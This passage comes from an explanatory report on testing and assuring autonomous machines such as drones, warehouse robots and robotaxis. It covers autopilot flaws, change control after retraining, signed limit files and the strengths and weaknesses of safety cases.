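- When an operator added a no-fly zone, the autopilot did not reliably recheck the route already loaded.
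- The autopilot accepted a circular flight boundary with a zero or negative radius.

A test that checked only the displayed mode would have missed the fault in the pause. Whether a test passes should depend on the machine's measured position and speed. The number of flaws is probably an underestimate, because the agents could not test 235 of their 428 suggestions in the simulator, and the log analysis missed 6 of 25 known flaws in a separate check.

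Earlier work had found similar problems. *Avis* (2021) injected sensor failures into the same two autopilots and found ten previously unknown bugs, some of which made drones crash or fly away. Starting the fallback was itself unsafe in some situations. *RouthSearch* (2025) found that with badly chosen control settings, ArduPilot's brake mode made a drone circle endlessly instead of stopping.

### Changes to models and limits

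The unchecked route and the faulty brake mode show that a change elsewhere can stop a limit or fallback from working. Every change therefore needs a record, an approval and a list of tests to repeat.

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained AI controller | Proof of the stopping rule, brake trials | Simulation, fault tests that involve the controller, the intervention count from zero |
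| New limits | Measured braking and delay | Exhaustive check with the new values, stored routes, fault tests at the new top speed |
| New scanner software | Brake trials | Delay measurements, frozen and late data |
| New tyres or motor settings | Proof of the logic | All stopping trials |
| New warehouse layout | Brake trials on the same floor | Map checks, blind corners, simulation |

The first row assumes that the new model uses the same units, timing and types of command as the old one. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping such interface descriptions as versioned records that change with the model. Engineers also have to recheck the demand rate they used to calculate the trip's required reliability.

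Restarting the count after every update requires a lot of repeated testing. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that also count safe operation from before a change, assuming that the change was an improvement. This assumption needs its own evidence because updates can fail. For example, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after an update meant to prevent it.

Limits need security for the same reason they need change control. In addition to the write protection and outside approval described earlier, the safety computer should verify a digital signature on the limits file at every start. The signature check still depends on sound hardware. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) warns that an attacker who disturbs a drone's processor at the right moment could make it skip a failsafe check. Companies must therefore also restrict physical access to the safety computer.

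### The safety case

The safety case brings all these results together. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that the robot causes fewer than one serious collision per 10 million hours. Supporting claims are that the hazard list is complete, the limits cover every hazard, the protective parts work and the assumptions hold in service. The tests mainly support the last two. The claim about the hazard list is usually the weakest, because no test can rule out a missing hazard.

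UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, lists what a safety case should address but sets no pass/fail criteria for performance. UN Regulation No. 185 also relies on a safety case. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as "sufficient" testing of a vehicle's fallback. The proposed guidance encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and how many, and drops earlier references to statistical methods for setting the sample size.

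The flexibility is understandable, since a shuttle on one route needs different scenarios from a taxi. But a manufacturer could write a persuasive justification for running only ten tests, and even if all ten succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 25.9%. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues for keeping statistics in such decisions. The guidance should at least require manufacturers to state the failure rate that their tests can rule out.

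Critics object that a safety case can become an argument for a decision already taken. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A robotaxi company that has already announced a launch date has an incentive to collect only favourable evidence.

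Supporters reply that a written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to attack. Assurance 2.0 builds on this by requiring the argument to include defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. For the warehouse robot, one defeater is that a wet floor halves its braking, and the company has to answer it by testing the robot on a wet floor or lowering its speed limit. The company should also fix the pass criteria before testing, keep the failed tests in the file, and let a reviewer outside the project delay the launch.
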